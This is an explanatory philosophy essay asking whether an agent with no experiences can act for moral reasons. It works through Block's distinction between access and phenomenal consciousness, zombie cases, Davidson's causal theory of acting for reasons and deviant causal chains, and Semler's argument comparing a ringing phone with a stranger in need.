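# Can a nonconscious agent act for moral reasons?

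## What does the question ask, and what does it take for granted?

People sometimes do the right thing because it is right, and sometimes for other reasons. In the first case, philosophers say, the person acts for a moral reason: the consideration that counts morally in favour of the act is also the one that moves the person to do it. Most human beings can do this at least sometimes. They also have experiences, such as feeling pain, seeing colours and being embarrassed. It is not obvious whether they need experiences in order to act for moral reasons, or whether the two merely occur together in creatures like us. Suppose an agent has no experiences of any kind, yet believes that helping a stranger is right and wants to do what is right. If it helps the stranger because of that belief and that desire, has it acted for a moral reason?

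The case comes from the philosopher Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025). The dispute behind it grew out of two bodies of work, one of which is about group agents. Christian List, Philip Pettit and others hold that a corporation can be a moral agent, without claiming that the corporation itself feels anything. Semler points out that this does not refute the view that moral agency requires consciousness, because a corporation still has conscious members and its agency may depend on theirs.

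The other body of work concerns artificial agents, which need not have conscious members. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) defended a "mind-less morality" in which a system can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma (2009) argued that every capacity necessary for moral agency requires consciousness. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argued that algorithms are not moral agents, mainly because they cannot feel. Semler kept the demanding, traditional criteria for moral agency and argued that a nonconscious being could meet them.

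Behdadi and Munthe surveyed the debate in 2020 and complained that it had become stuck in an opposition between "standard" and "functionalist" conceptions of moral agency. The complaint has some merit. An agent with no mental states has no beliefs about what is right, so a defence of "mind-less morality" and an attack on nonconscious moral agents can easily be about different kinds of agent. The stranger case is narrower and more useful, because the agent in it has a mind of some sort and lacks only experience.

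### Two kinds of consciousness

That description makes sense only if we can at least conceive of a mind without experiences. The standard way to distinguish the two comes from *On a Confusion about a Function of Consciousness* (Block 1994), which argues that the word "consciousness" covers several different things.

Phenomenal consciousness is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when you feel the pain of a stubbed toe or taste coffee. Block concedes that no one can define it without circularity and that the best anyone can do is point to examples.

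A state is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block gives speech the least weight of these so that chimpanzees' states can count as access-conscious. Someone packing for a trip to Zurich brings a passport because she believes that Switzerland is a separate country. Her belief is access-conscious because she can reason from it, act on it, and state it. This leaves open whether it feels like anything to hold the belief.

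The two kinds usually occur together, but Block describes an ordinary situation in which they seem not to. You are deep in conversation when, at noon, you suddenly realise that a pneumatic drill has been digging up the street outside for some time. On Block's reading, you were phenomenally conscious of the noise all along, but you became access conscious of it only at noon, when you could think about it or do anything about it.

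The reverse case, access without experience, is stranger. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex can reliably guess whether an X or an O has appeared in the blind part of their visual field, while insisting that they see nothing there. They have neither kind of consciousness of the letter, since they cannot use the information until somebody makes them guess. Block imagines a patient who needs no prompting and simply knows that there is an X, in the way that some people just know which way is north. That patient's visual information would be access-conscious, without any visual experience. Block knows of no actual patient like this and claims only that the case is conceivable. A conceivable case is enough to start from when the question is what acting for a moral reason requires in principle, though the lack of real ones is some reason for caution about how easily access and experience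 can be separated in human beings.

Confusing the two kinds of consciousness, experience and access, makes the question look easier than it is. A person under general anaesthetic does nothing for any reason, moral or otherwise, but the anaesthetic removes both experience and access, so the example cannot show which of them acting for a reason requires. Block finds the same mistake in arguments about blindsight. Theorists notice that patients cannot make rational use of information about stimuli in their blind field, and they attribute this to the missing experience, although making information available for rational use is plainly the function of access.

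From here on, "consciousness" without an adjective means phenomenal consciousness. Unlike a patient under anaesthetic, the agent in the stranger case can draw on its beliefs, reason from them and report them. Semler considers such abilities plainly necessary for moral agency. Véliz writes mostly about sentience, by which she means the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. A being that saw colours but never felt anything pleasant or unpleasant would be conscious but not sentient, so it would meet a general requirement of consciousness but not her requirement of sentience.

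### The zombie

Philosophers use zombies as an example of full access without any experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* (2003) describes them as imaginary creatures exactly like us in every physical respect but without conscious experience. Hardly anyone thinks zombies exist, but many philosophers think they are conceivable and some think they are possible. If they are possible, physicalism, the view that everything is physical, seems to be false.

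For questions about action, we need only imagine a zombie that functions as a human being does, whatever it is made of. Block's example is a robot that carries out the same computations as a person, in a silicon brain that gives rise to no experience. Such a zombie allows a controlled comparison with its human twin. If both touch a hot stove, both scream and pull back a hand, but only the human is in pain. If the human can act for moral reasons and the zombie cannot, the difference must lie in experience, because everything else is the same.

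Some philosophers reject the comparison because they hold that the right kind of information processing just is consciousness, so a perfect functional duplicate would be conscious too. The stranger case may survive this objection, since an agent could perhaps have a few moral beliefs and desires without matching a human being in every function. Véliz accepts that creatures who behave like moral agents without feeling anything are conceivable, but questions whether they are conceivable *as moral agents*. Describing their behaviour is not enough to settle that, for a reason that goes back to Kant.

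### Kant's shopkeeper

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant describes a merchant who charges everyone the same fair price, including children. A prudent merchant in a busy town has good commercial reasons to keep his prices fixed, and Kant supposes that this merchant acts only for those reasons, not from affection for his customers or a principle of honesty. Kant says the merchant acts in conformity with duty but not from duty. In a discussion of the *Groundwork*, Velleman adds a second shopkeeper, who would rather cheat his customers and gives them the correct change only because cheating is forbidden.

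An inspector who checked the tills would find no difference between the two shops, but Kant thought the difference in motive was important. Part of his explanation is that conformity without the right ground is "contingent and precarious". A motive unrelated to morality will produce the right action now and then, when circumstances favour it. If overcharging children became safe and profitable, the first shopkeeper would no longer have a reason to be fair to them, but the second still would. One can accept this without accepting Kant's harsher view that even help given out of sympathy has no moral worth.

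Acting for a moral reason, then, takes more than doing what morality recommends. Writers on artificial agents have taken over the distinction. Véliz reports a scale proposed by the philosopher James Moor, with four kinds of ethical agent:

- ethical impact agents, whose actions have ethical consequences, as those of most automated systems do
- implicit ethical agents, such as cash machines, which somebody has designed with ethics in mind
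- explicit ethical agents, which act *from* ethics and can work out solutions to ethical problems for themselves
- full ethical agents, which can do all this and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will

Véliz argues that the last two categories are one, because nothing could identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately without sentience. The agent that helps the stranger fits neither category neatly. It has beliefs about strangers and about what is right, so it has intentionality, meaning that its states are about things, but it is not conscious. Moor's top category combines intentionality and consciousness, and the stranger case is a way of asking what happens when an agent has intentionality without consciousness.

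### Belief, desire and moral concepts

Definitions of belief and desire can settle in advance, either way, whether a nonconscious agent can act for moral reasons, so it is best to begin with minimal ones. Philosophers usually take believing something to mean taking it to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) adds that this need not involve actively reflecting on it, since an ordinary adult believes a vast number of things but has only a few of them in mind at any moment.

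On a thin definition, a desire is an attitude towards how things are to be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* contrasts this with belief, which is true if the world is as the believer takes it to be, whereas a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the agent wants it. Most theorists add that a desire disposes its owner to act. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, if Nora desires tea, she is disposed to get herself some. On the most widely held theory, the desire is just that disposition, and any warm feelings about tea are side effects. Other theories give feeling a larger part, and the thin definition is neutral between all of these theories.

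Moral concepts include right, wrong, obligatory and permissible. An agent needs at least one of them to believe that helping is right, and not merely that helping would make the stranger safer. Semler observes that toddlers can act but are not yet moral agents, because they lack moral concepts. Himma and Semler partly agree about what it takes to have such concepts. Himma expects a moral agent to grasp basic principles, such as that it is wrong to harm people intentionally without justification, to notice which facts make a principle relevant, and to apply it correctly in clear cases. Semler would ask for much the same, but they disagree about whether a being could have these abilities without ever having felt anything.

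### A conditional question

In the stranger case, we assume that the agent never has an experience, that it believes helping the stranger is right, that it wants to do what is right, and that it helps because of this belief and desire. The question is whether it has then acted for a moral reason.

The question is whether a nonconscious agent could act for moral reasons if it had beliefs. People often object that a machine has no beliefs. This may well be true of a particular machine, but it doesn't answer a question about what would follow if the machine had them. Similarly, if someone asks whether a person who returns a lost wallet out of honesty deserves thanks, replying that nobody ever returns a wallet out of honesty doesn't tell them whether such a person would deserve it.

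An example from Véliz shows how easily the two kinds of reply get mixed. A robot sees someone struggling with heavy groceries and offers to carry them. In her view, the person's struggle is an instruction for the robot, not a reason, because the robot has no desires and because it has no idea what it feels like when your arms hurt. On the first ground, she rejects the condition. The second could hold even of a robot that did have desires, so it begins a real argument for answering "no".

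It is legitimate to reject the condition, but doing so does not answer the question. If no being without experiences could believe that something is right, a "yes" would be correct but would describe no possible agent. We therefore need to find out whether the conclusion follows from the condition, which depends on what it is to act for a reason, and whether anything could meet the condition, which depends on what beliefs and desires are.

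The condition also doesn't address responsibility. Semler defines a moral agent as one that can act from moral reasons and can be morally responsible for what it does, but the stranger case concerns only the first requirement. Himma thinks it irrational to praise or blame anything that cannot feel states like pride and shame. Someone could agree with him, decline to praise the agent, and still hold that it helped the stranger for a moral reason.

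### Never conscious, or not conscious this time

People often confuse the question with a related one about ordinary human beings. To be a moral agent is to have certain capacities, which the agent exercises on particular occasions. Semler therefore separates the claim that only a conscious being can have these capacities from the claim that consciousness must play a part each time someone exercises them.

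Everyday actions challenge the second claim. Drivers brake and steer without noticing each movement. A passer-by may pull a child back from the kerb before consciously thinking of the child's safety. Many people would say the passer-by acted for a moral reason. If so, a moral agent need not always be conscious of its reasons. Semler counts Nomy Arpaly and George Sher among the philosophers who hold views of this general sort.

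These examples do not show that a being with no consciousness at all could act for moral reasons. The driver and the passer-by are conscious people, and what they do without noticing may depend on years of conscious learning and feeling. A defender of the consciousness requirement can therefore accept every such example. If acting for a moral reason always required the agent to experience something at the time, a being that never experienced anything could never do it. This conclusion depends on the requirement being one of experience, because if agents need only have access to their reasons, the agent that helps the stranger already meets the requirement.

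## What makes an action one that is done for a reason?

Before moving on to the stranger, Semler uses the example of a ringing phone to show that a nonconscious agent can act for ordinary reasons. The agent wants to talk to a friend, believes the friend is calling, and picks up. Nothing moral is at stake, so this is a good case for finding out what acting for a reason involves in general.

"Reason" here means a motivating reason, a reason for which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes these from normative reasons, which favour an action. Suppose a friend is calling to tell an agent that its kitchen is on fire. The fire strongly favours picking up, but an agent that doesn't know about the fire doesn't pick up for that reason. Most accounts of what makes a consideration the agent's own reason build on, or react against, a 1963 essay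 by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, later collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

### Attitude, belief and cause

According to Davidson, someone who acts for a reason meets three conditions:

- The agent has a favourable attitude, or "pro attitude", toward actions of a certain kind. The agent with the phone favours actions that let it talk to its friend.
- The agent believes that this action is of that kind. It believes that if it picks up now, it will be talking to its friend.
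- The attitude and the belief together cause the action.

Davidson uses "pro attitude" broadly, to cover wants, urges, moral views, aesthetic principles and a sense of duty, so a desire to do what is right qualifies. An agent can have a pro attitude towards an action without thinking it worthwhile. He imagines a man who has always had a yen to drink a can of paint, but who doesn't think this worth doing even when he finally gives in.

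An agent can act for a reason even if the belief behind the action is false. A man who wants to go to London, England, boards a plane marked "London" that is bound for London, Ontario. His reason still explains why he boarded it. Similarly, an agent that answers the phone because it believes a friend is calling does so in order to talk to the friend, even if the caller turns out to be selling insurance.

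Whether a reason explains an action also depends on how we describe the action. In Davidson's example, he flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. In his view, these are three descriptions of a single action. His wish to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but it gives him no reason for alerting the prowler.

None of this requires the agent to go through any reasoning. In a later essay, Davidson requires only that someone who acts with an intention have attitudes and beliefs from which he could have reasoned his way to the action, if he had been aware of them and had enough time.

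### Why the reason has to be a cause

Davidson's main argument for the causal condition is that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Suppose a phone rings next to a sleeping baby, and an agent answers it. The agent wants to talk to its friend and believes the friend is calling. It also wants the baby to stay asleep and believes that answering will stop the ringing. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make sense of the action, but only the desire to keep the baby asleep moves the agent to answer. The desire to talk to the friend plays no part in its answering.

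In another story, the agent has the same beliefs and desires and moves its hand in the same way, but it picks up to talk to its friend. Davidson thinks the stories differ in what caused the movement. Without causation, we can't explain the "because" in "it picked up because it wanted to talk to its friend". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* makes the same point with a man called Larry, who goes to the barber for a haircut, although he also wants a cream soda and believes he can get one there. Philosophers call the demand to explain such differences without causes "Davidson's Challenge".

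This position was unpopular in 1963. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute, reports that many philosophers denied that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" cites the decision as a cause of the kneeling. One of them, A. I. Melden, argued that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, whereas the desire to signal a turn is logically tied to signalling one intentionally. The usual reply is that the logical tie is between the descriptions of the desire and the action, which can still be separate things, just as the sun and a burn are separate even though a burn counts as a sunburn only if the sun caused it.

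Some philosophers still try to meet the challenge without causes. On a teleological view, an explanation by reasons cites the agent's goal, which we identify by asking what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Mary eats asparagus for her health rather than the taste if she would still have eaten it had it tasted bad, but not had it been unhealthy. This test works less well when the agent has a backup reason. Suppose the agent picked up because of the baby, but would otherwise have picked up to talk to its friend. Its picking up then didn't depend on the baby, although the baby was its actual reason. A causal account handles such cases more easily, and causalism is still probably the most widely accepted theory of intentional action. The choice between the two accounts matters less to the question about consciousness than it might seem, because one can describe both a causal history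 and a pattern of goal-directed behaviour without mentioning experience.

In the original dispute over whether reasons are causes, Melden challenged those who thought they were to name the event that makes a driver raise his arm to signal, perhaps "some particular feeling or experience". Davidson replied that the driver notices his turn coming up, and that calling this an experience, let alone a feeling, would be an exaggeration. He was thinking of human drivers, so he did not ask whether something that never had experiences could notice a turn. But he gives noticing the causal role of taking in information, and does not require it to feel like anything.

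In the same essay, however, he says that the expression of a desire in feelings is one of the essential criteria for having it. One could therefore argue that an agent that never feels anything has no desires. That would challenge our description of the agent, but it wouldn't affect the account of how desires lead to action.

### When the cause works in the wrong way

Davidson came to see that his three conditions are not enough. In a 1973 essay, he describes a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire gave him a reason to let go and caused him to let go, but he did not do it intentionally or for a reason.

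The same can happen with the phone. The agent's desire to talk to its friend and its belief that the friend is calling could cause a spasm in its arm that knocks the receiver off the hook and connects the call. If the agent is a robot, the two states could cause the spasm by overloading a motor.

Philosophers call these cases deviant causal chains. In the climber's case, the chain goes wrong inside the agent, but it can also go wrong outside. In an example that Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The man fired intentionally, but he doesn't seem to have killed his victim intentionally.

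Davidson never found a way to rule out the climber's case. It doesn't help to require that the belief and desire make the climber want to loosen his hold, because we can then ask how that want made him do it. Davidson could say only that the attitudes must cause the action "in the right way", and he despaired of spelling out what that way is.

In the stranger case, we assumed that the agent helps because of its belief and desire. This assumption has to exclude cases where the belief and desire merely make the agent stumble, so that it happens to knock the stranger out of the path of a car. Semler leaves open which kind of causal connection acting for a reason requires. Leaving this open is harmless only if a nonconscious agent's beliefs and desires could have the right kind of connection to its actions, so we need to look at the candidates.

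One proposal is to consider what happens during the action as well as what comes before it. Frankfurt argued that purposive behaviour is guided behaviour, and Setiya says that the agent's desire must keep guiding the behaviour toward what the agent desires. An agent that answers the phone in the normal way adjusts its reach, tightens its grip if the phone begins to slip, and brings the phone to its ear, whereas nothing guides the spasm in this way. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, recommends giving up on rescuing the causal theory and starting from guidance instead, since control is what identifies agency.

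Other philosophers, including Peacocke, Bishop and Smith, require the action to be sensitive to circumstances and to the agent's information. The climber's action does not meet this requirement, because his hands would have opened the same way even if the rope had been stickier or he had realised that a safety latch secured it to his hips. By contrast, an agent that picks up the phone to talk to its friend would let it ring if the screen showed an unknown number, and would look for it if it were in another room.

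In *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, Schlosser appeals to something like a competence. He holds that a causal chain is not deviant if each link is the exercise of a disposition that makes sense of what follows. A disposition to answer the phone when one wants to talk to the caller is one example. The climber may well have a disposition to lose his grip when he is frightened, but that disposition doesn't make his letting go any more reasonable.

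Philosophers have suggested other solutions but haven't agreed on one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers of action now commonly treat intentions as distinct states that can't be reduced to beliefs and desires. An agent may want both to talk to its friend and to finish its work, and neither desire settles whether it will answer the phone. Mele proposed that forming the intention must be the immediate cause of the action. For cases like the wild pigs, Mele and Moser add that the outcome must roughly follow the agent's plan. Others appeal to the mechanisms that control attention and movement. *Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?* (Chen, 2025) discusses one version of that idea.

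As stated, none of these proposals mentions experience. Guidance, sensitivity and competence concern what a system does with its information, and a zombie corrects its grip on the phone just as its human twin does. The climber's case also suggests that feeling is not sufficient for action, since he presumably feels his alarm vividly and still does not act, but experience could still be necessary. As long as nobody knows what the right way for a reason to cause an action is, someone could suggest that the agent has to feel itself guiding the action. But they would need to explain why the zombie's corrections don't count as guidance, without just repeating that it is a zombie.

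### Are reasons facts?

Suppose a friend calls and you pick up the phone. For Davidson, your reason for picking up is a pair of mental states. Dancy, Alvarez and others object that your reason is the fact that your friend is calling. Starzak and Schlicht (2023) review the dispute in *Can affordances be reasons?* and agree that reasons are facts.

In an example from Alvarez, a doctor asks Mathilde to fast for twenty-four hours because she is having an operation the next day. This is a good reason for her to fast. If she does as the doctor asks, it is also the reason for which she fasts, and it explains why she turns down an invitation to dinner. It seems obvious that Mathilde can act for the reason that favours fasting, but she never could if normative reasons were facts and motivating reasons were mental states.

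Besides, Mathilde acts in the light of the operation, not her believing that there will be one. Alvarez thinks talk of beliefs as reasons is ambiguous. "Belief" can mean someone's state of believing or what she believes, and only what she believes can be her reason.

The view is harder to apply when the belief is false. If the caller is selling insurance, the agent can't have picked up because of the fact that the friend was calling, since there was no such fact. Alvarez says that in such cases people act for an "apparent reason", and that we explain what they did by what they believed and wanted.

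Facts may well be the better candidates for reasons, but an agent still needs a mind to act on them. An agent can't act on the fire in the kitchen if it doesn't know about it. Those who identify reasons with facts therefore need some psychological link between the agent and the fact, and they usually require the agent to endorse the reason explicitly. Starzak and Schlicht think this is too demanding. They cite Arruda and Povinelli's example of a professional footballer who dribbles to the left of a defender. He does so for reasons, but he relies on habits from training without explicitly endorsing anything.

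Semler follows Davidson in saying that the desire to chat and the belief about the caller "constitute a reason". Someone persuaded by Alvarez would say instead that the agent's reason is that its friend is calling, and that the belief and desire enable it to act for that reason. The example works on either view, because the agent needs the same psychological states.

### Taking something as a reason

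Another objection is that belief, desire and causation leave out whether the agent sees anything good in the action. The man who drinks the paint wants to drink it and knows what he is doing, but he sees no good in it. Davidson would reply that an action done for a reason always has something to be said for it from the agent's point of view, though he concedes that this kind of justification is "somewhat anaemic".

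Schlosser sets a stronger condition. He thinks that in the fullest sense we act for a reason only when we take something as a reason, that is, as counting in favour of what we do. He describes a man called George, to whom racist thoughts sometimes come when he is deciding what to do, including thoughts about how to bring about racist ends. George doesn't take these thoughts as reasons, and dismisses them because they conflict with his values.

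The difficulty is to explain what taking something as a reason consists in without requiring too much reflection. On Schlosser's reading, Scanlon requires the agent to have reflected on the consideration and concluded that it really is a reason. Schlosser objects that children and adolescents often take things as reasons without having done this, and that adults in unfamiliar situations do so too. He proposes a set of dispositions instead. An agent that is deciding what to do takes its friend's call as a reason for picking up if:

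- it takes it that the friend is calling
- this disposes it to pick up
- it is aware that this disposes it to pick up
- it is disposed to offer "my friend is calling" as a justification when the question comes up
- its disposition to offer this justification causes its disposition to pick up, and does so without deviance

Schlosser's clause about awareness, the natural one for a defender of the consciousness requirement to cite, applies only to practical reasoning. When someone locks the door out of habit on leaving the house, Schlosser requires only that the person be disposed to give the reason and that this disposition help to bring about the action. Whether the awareness required in practical reasoning has to be conscious is a separate question.

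Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, says that an action is "done for reasons" only if the agent is aware of its reasons as reasons and acts partly because of this awareness. The agent must have some understanding of how those reasons could justify the action. An action can have a purpose without meeting these conditions. People running for a bus may not know whether they are trying to reach it before it leaves or hoping that the driver will see them and wait. Their running has a purpose and is sensible, but they don't run because they see why it is sensible. Infants, dogs and rats can also act purposively, although they show no sign of reflecting on reasons.

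To show that acting on a belief is not enough for acting for a reason, he describes Richard, who wants a subordinate to think well of him. Richard believes she is very wealthy, and this belief and his desire together cause him to do her favours. Yet he also believes that favouritism doesn't impress wealthy people, so by his own beliefs he is defeating his purpose. Her wealth is not Richard's reason for doing the favours, even though he does them because he believes she is wealthy.

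The example is convincing, but it does not refute Davidson. His account requires the agent to believe that the action is of the kind the agent favours, and Richard believes the opposite. The agent with the phone has the required belief, since it thinks that picking up will let it talk to its friend.

Taking something as a reason therefore adds most where an agent knows how to get what it wants but sees no good in getting it. The stranger case is stronger than the phone case in this respect, because the agent with the phone may just want to chat, while an agent that believes helping is right already has a view about what favors helping. Schlosser admits that how much more we should require is partly a matter of terminology. He accepts that three-year-olds and animals act for reasons in weaker senses, as long as we remember that adults can do more.

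### What any account must include

Despite these disagreements, any plausible account has to include the following:

- The agent wants something, at least in the broad sense in which anyone who acts intentionally wants to do what they are doing.
- It has taken in the relevant consideration, correctly or not.
- It connects that consideration with the action, by believing that the action serves its aim or by seeing the consideration as counting in favour of the action.
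- The consideration is the one that moves the agent on this occasion, and is not idle.
- It moves the agent in a way that leaves the agent in control of what it does, unlike the climber.

None of these conditions explicitly requires experience. Butterfill comes closest to adding it when he writes that people who act for reasons characteristically feel that what they are doing is reasonable. But that describes what acting for reasons is normally like for us, and his definition requires only that the agent be aware of its reasons and act partly because of that awareness. Someone who accepts these conditions but thinks acting for moral reasons requires consciousness has to argue either that wanting something, or seeing it as a reason, already involves experience, or that acting for moral reasons requires a further condition.

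## Do moral reasons need anything that ordinary reasons do not?

Someone might accept everything about the ringing phone and still draw a line at morality. On this view, an agent without experiences can pick up the phone to talk to its friend, but it can't help a stranger because helping is right. Semler finds this implausible, and her argument against it takes only a few lines. Step by step, it goes like this:

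1. A nonconscious agent can act for ordinary reasons, as it does when it picks up the phone to talk to its friend.
2. A nonconscious agent can believe that helping a stranger is morally right, and it can want to do what is morally right.
3. When an agent with this belief and this desire helps the stranger, it acts for a moral reason.
4. So a nonconscious agent can act for a moral reason.

The conclusion doesn't strictly depend on the first premise. The phone case is meant to make the third premise believable. If wanting to chat and believing that a friend is calling can give an agent an ordinary reason to act on, it is hard to see why wanting to do right and believing that helping is right couldn't give it a moral one.

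### The phone and the stranger side by side

We can compare the two cases using the conditions that any plausible account of acting for a reason has to include.

| Condition | The phone | The stranger |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wants something | To talk to its friend | To do what is right |
| It has taken in a consideration | The friend is calling | The stranger needs help |
| It connects the consideration with the action | It believes that picking up will let it talk to its friend | It believes that helping the stranger is right |
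| The consideration moves it | It picks up because of the call, and not to keep the baby asleep | It helps because helping is right, and not to earn a reward |
| It stays in control | It would let an unknown number ring | It would stop if the stranger turned down the help |

The agent wants, notices and believes different things in the two cases, but its attitudes combine and lead to action in the same way.

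Semler asks more of a moral agent than this. The agent must pick out the features of a situation that matter morally, treat them as counting for or against an action, and change its decision when the reasons change. In her example, Aleks can take a quick path home and injure a bystander, or take a slower path and injure nobody. He might notice that the injury matters morally without treating it as a reason to take the slower path. Someone else might know that pain counts against an action but fail to notice when people are in pain, because he can't read their faces.

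Both failures can also occur with ordinary reasons. An agent could know that its friend is calling but not treat this as a reason to pick up, or it could be keen to talk but not recognise the ringtone. Both kinds of reason can also change an agent's decision. In another of her examples, an agent dividing money between two people would divide it differently if it learned that one had stolen from the other. An agent about to answer its phone would let it ring if it remembered that it was in a library. So even on this fuller account, moral reasons seem to involve the same abilities as ordinary ones.

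### Two gaps in the argument

As stated, the third premise is false, because an agent can have one reason and act on another. If the stranger has offered the agent fifty pounds, the agent might have the right belief and desire but help only for the money. Semler clearly doesn't mean to include such cases, since she later describes the agent as helping "because it is the right thing to do". The premise should therefore require the agent to help for that reason.

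Sandis, in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, separates the reasons why we act from the reasons for which we act. Oversleeping can explain why you missed a lecture without being a consideration you acted on, but you do act on it if you see a doctor because you keep oversleeping. Similarly, an agent can help someone because it believes helping is right, yet not act on that belief. Suppose it spends so long satisfying itself that helping a stranger is right that it misses its train, and then helps only because it has an hour to fill. Its moral belief is part of the reason why it helped, but not the reason for which it helped.

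The third premise should therefore say that an agent acts for a moral reason if its belief and desire move it to help in the way that such attitudes move anyone who acts for a reason. This wording also excludes deviant causal chains. It makes the third premise much easier to defend, but the second premise must now be stronger. It must say that a nonconscious agent can have moral attitudes and that these can move it in this way. The phone case helps here because it is already an example of beliefs and desires moving a nonconscious agent.

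An agent may be able to act for some kinds of reason but not for others. *Blameworthiness, Control, and Consciousness* (Hatcher 2022) discusses Nomy Arpaly's example of a dog that ruins a child's favourite toy dinosaur. A dog may well run to the door because its owner is home. But the fact that a toy is someone's favourite can't be the dog's reason for leaving it alone, since the dog has no grasp of "mine", "favourite" or "dinosaur". Arpaly thinks animals can't act for moral reasons because they lack the necessary concepts.

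Semler's argument depends heavily on moral concepts. For her, having a concept means being able to use it accurately and appropriately. For moral concepts, this probably includes telling moral rules from conventions. Most children can do this. They judge that hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine with the teacher's permission.

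Hatcher doubts that concepts set moral agents apart. If he had Superman's X-ray vision, he argues, it would be odd if he couldn't, even in principle, see what Superman sees with it. Similarly, a being that could represent ordinary reasons the way we do should be able to represent moral ones. He also thinks moral concepts may be simpler than they look. If utilitarianism is true, the basic ones are concepts like pain, pleasure and cause, and chimps that fight seem to know something about what causes pain.

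He admits that the X-ray analogy is inconclusive. An animal with excellent eyesight can look at a chessboard and never see that someone has blundered a queen, because the animal doesn't understand chess.

An agent that could act for ordinary reasons but not for moral ones might be in the same position, in which case it would need moral concepts. Whether it would have to feel anything to acquire them is a separate question. The chimps' grasp of pain wouldn't be enough for the stranger case anyway, because the agent there believes that helping is *right*.

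### Where a defender can resist

Once we have closed both gaps, anyone who still thinks that acting for moral reasons requires consciousness must defend at least one of these claims:

- A being without experiences cannot have the belief or the desire.
- It can have them, but they cannot move it in the right way unless it consciously recognises its reason.
- It can have them and can act for other reasons, but moral reasons move only beings that feel.

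The claim about beliefs and desires has a broad and a narrow form. Véliz takes the broad one when she says that a robot has no desires. She adds that you can't persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and can only programme it one way or another. If this holds for every nonconscious agent, none of them acts even for ordinary reasons, such as picking up a phone to talk to a friend. On the narrow form, they can't have moral attitudes, perhaps because nobody can fully grasp what "wrong" means without feeling moral emotions, but this doesn't rule out their acting for ordinary reasons.

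Requiring conscious recognition raises a similar choice. If an agent must consciously recognise any reason it acts on, the agent in the phone case doesn't act for a reason either. A defender could require this only for moral reasons, but would then have to explain why an agent can act on a friend's call, and not on a stranger's need, without consciously recognising it. The requirement also depends on what "consciously" means. Hatcher argues that people are blameworthy only for responding to reasons they are conscious of, but by "conscious" he means that the reason is available to their reasoning. He takes no stand on how this availability relates to experience, and the agent that helps the stranger could meet his condition.

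The claim about feeling is the only one of the three that is specifically about morality, so it looks like the best choice for someone who accepts the phone case. In Véliz's version, beings that do not feel cannot value anything, and beings that do not value anything cannot act for moral reasons. But the agent in the phone case seems to value its friend's company. If wanting to talk to a friend involves valuing, her argument rules out the phone case too. If it doesn't, she needs to say what valuing a stranger's welfare adds to wanting the stranger to be well.

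The claim that nonconscious agents can't act for moral reasons could be true even if it implies that they can't act for ordinary reasons either, since perhaps no being without experiences ever acts for any reason. But moral reasons would then need nothing that ordinary reasons don't, and the disagreement would be about what it takes to have a mind. This also affects practical arguments. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, disputes the argument that deploying autonomous weapons is wrong, however good their decisions are, because they can't act for the right reasons. If they can't because they have no beliefs or desires, they can't act for the wrong reasons either, and the same would be true of a driverless ambulance.

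### Who has to prove what?

Semler concedes that she hasn't shown consciousness to be unnecessary for moral agency. Nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness, so she grants that her view is partly speculative. But she thinks she has shifted the burden of proof to those who keep the consciousness requirement. They must now explain why a nonconscious agent doesn't properly meet her conditions, or name another capacity that moral agency needs and that depends on consciousness.

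This is fair to people who accept the phone case. They already agree that a belief and a desire can move an agent in the right way without any experience, so if they think the stranger case requires something more, they should say what it is and why. People who reject the phone case haven't agreed to this, so she first has to argue to them that beliefs and desires don't require experience.

People also disagree about where the argument should start. *Responsibility and Consciousness* (King and Carruthers 2022) starts by granting a strong presumption that consciousness is important for moral responsibility, but concludes that responsibility does not require it. Neil Levy argues that zombies can do everything we can do, that we can do whatever moral responsibility takes, and that zombies can therefore do it too. *Equal Rights for Zombies?* (Madva 2019) replies that if responsibility requires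 the capacity to feel resentment or gratitude, we can do something zombies can't, so Levy's first step begs the question.

Semler's argument is less vulnerable to this objection, because she asks of each capacity separately whether it needs experience. But her third premise, even after the repair, is that a belief and a desire that move the agent in the right way are enough for acting for a moral reason. Anyone who thinks that moral reasons move only beings that feel will deny this. The similarity to the phone case gives them a reason to reconsider, but it can't prove them wrong.

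She also objects that those who count only *conscious* intentional actions towards moral agency may end up treating everything that conscious people do nonconsciously as a failure of moral agency. On that view, a passer-by who pulls a child back from the kerb before thinking about it would not have acted for a moral reason.

The charge is a good one against anyone who thinks an agent must be conscious of something each time it acts. But a defender could instead require just the capacity for consciousness. Madva proposes a requirement of this kind for responsibility, following P. F. Strawson, who put emotions such as resentment and gratitude at the centre of our practice of holding people responsible. On this view, a responsible agent must be capable of feeling such emotions. The passer-by has this capacity even if she feels nothing as she grabs the child, whereas a zombie lacks it. Semler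 can't object that this changes the subject, since her own topic is the capacity for moral agency.

But suppose the passer-by's capacity for feeling plays no part when she acts, and a zombie pulls back another child because of the same belief and desire. The reply doesn't explain why having this capacity would mean that she acts for a moral reason and the zombie doesn't.

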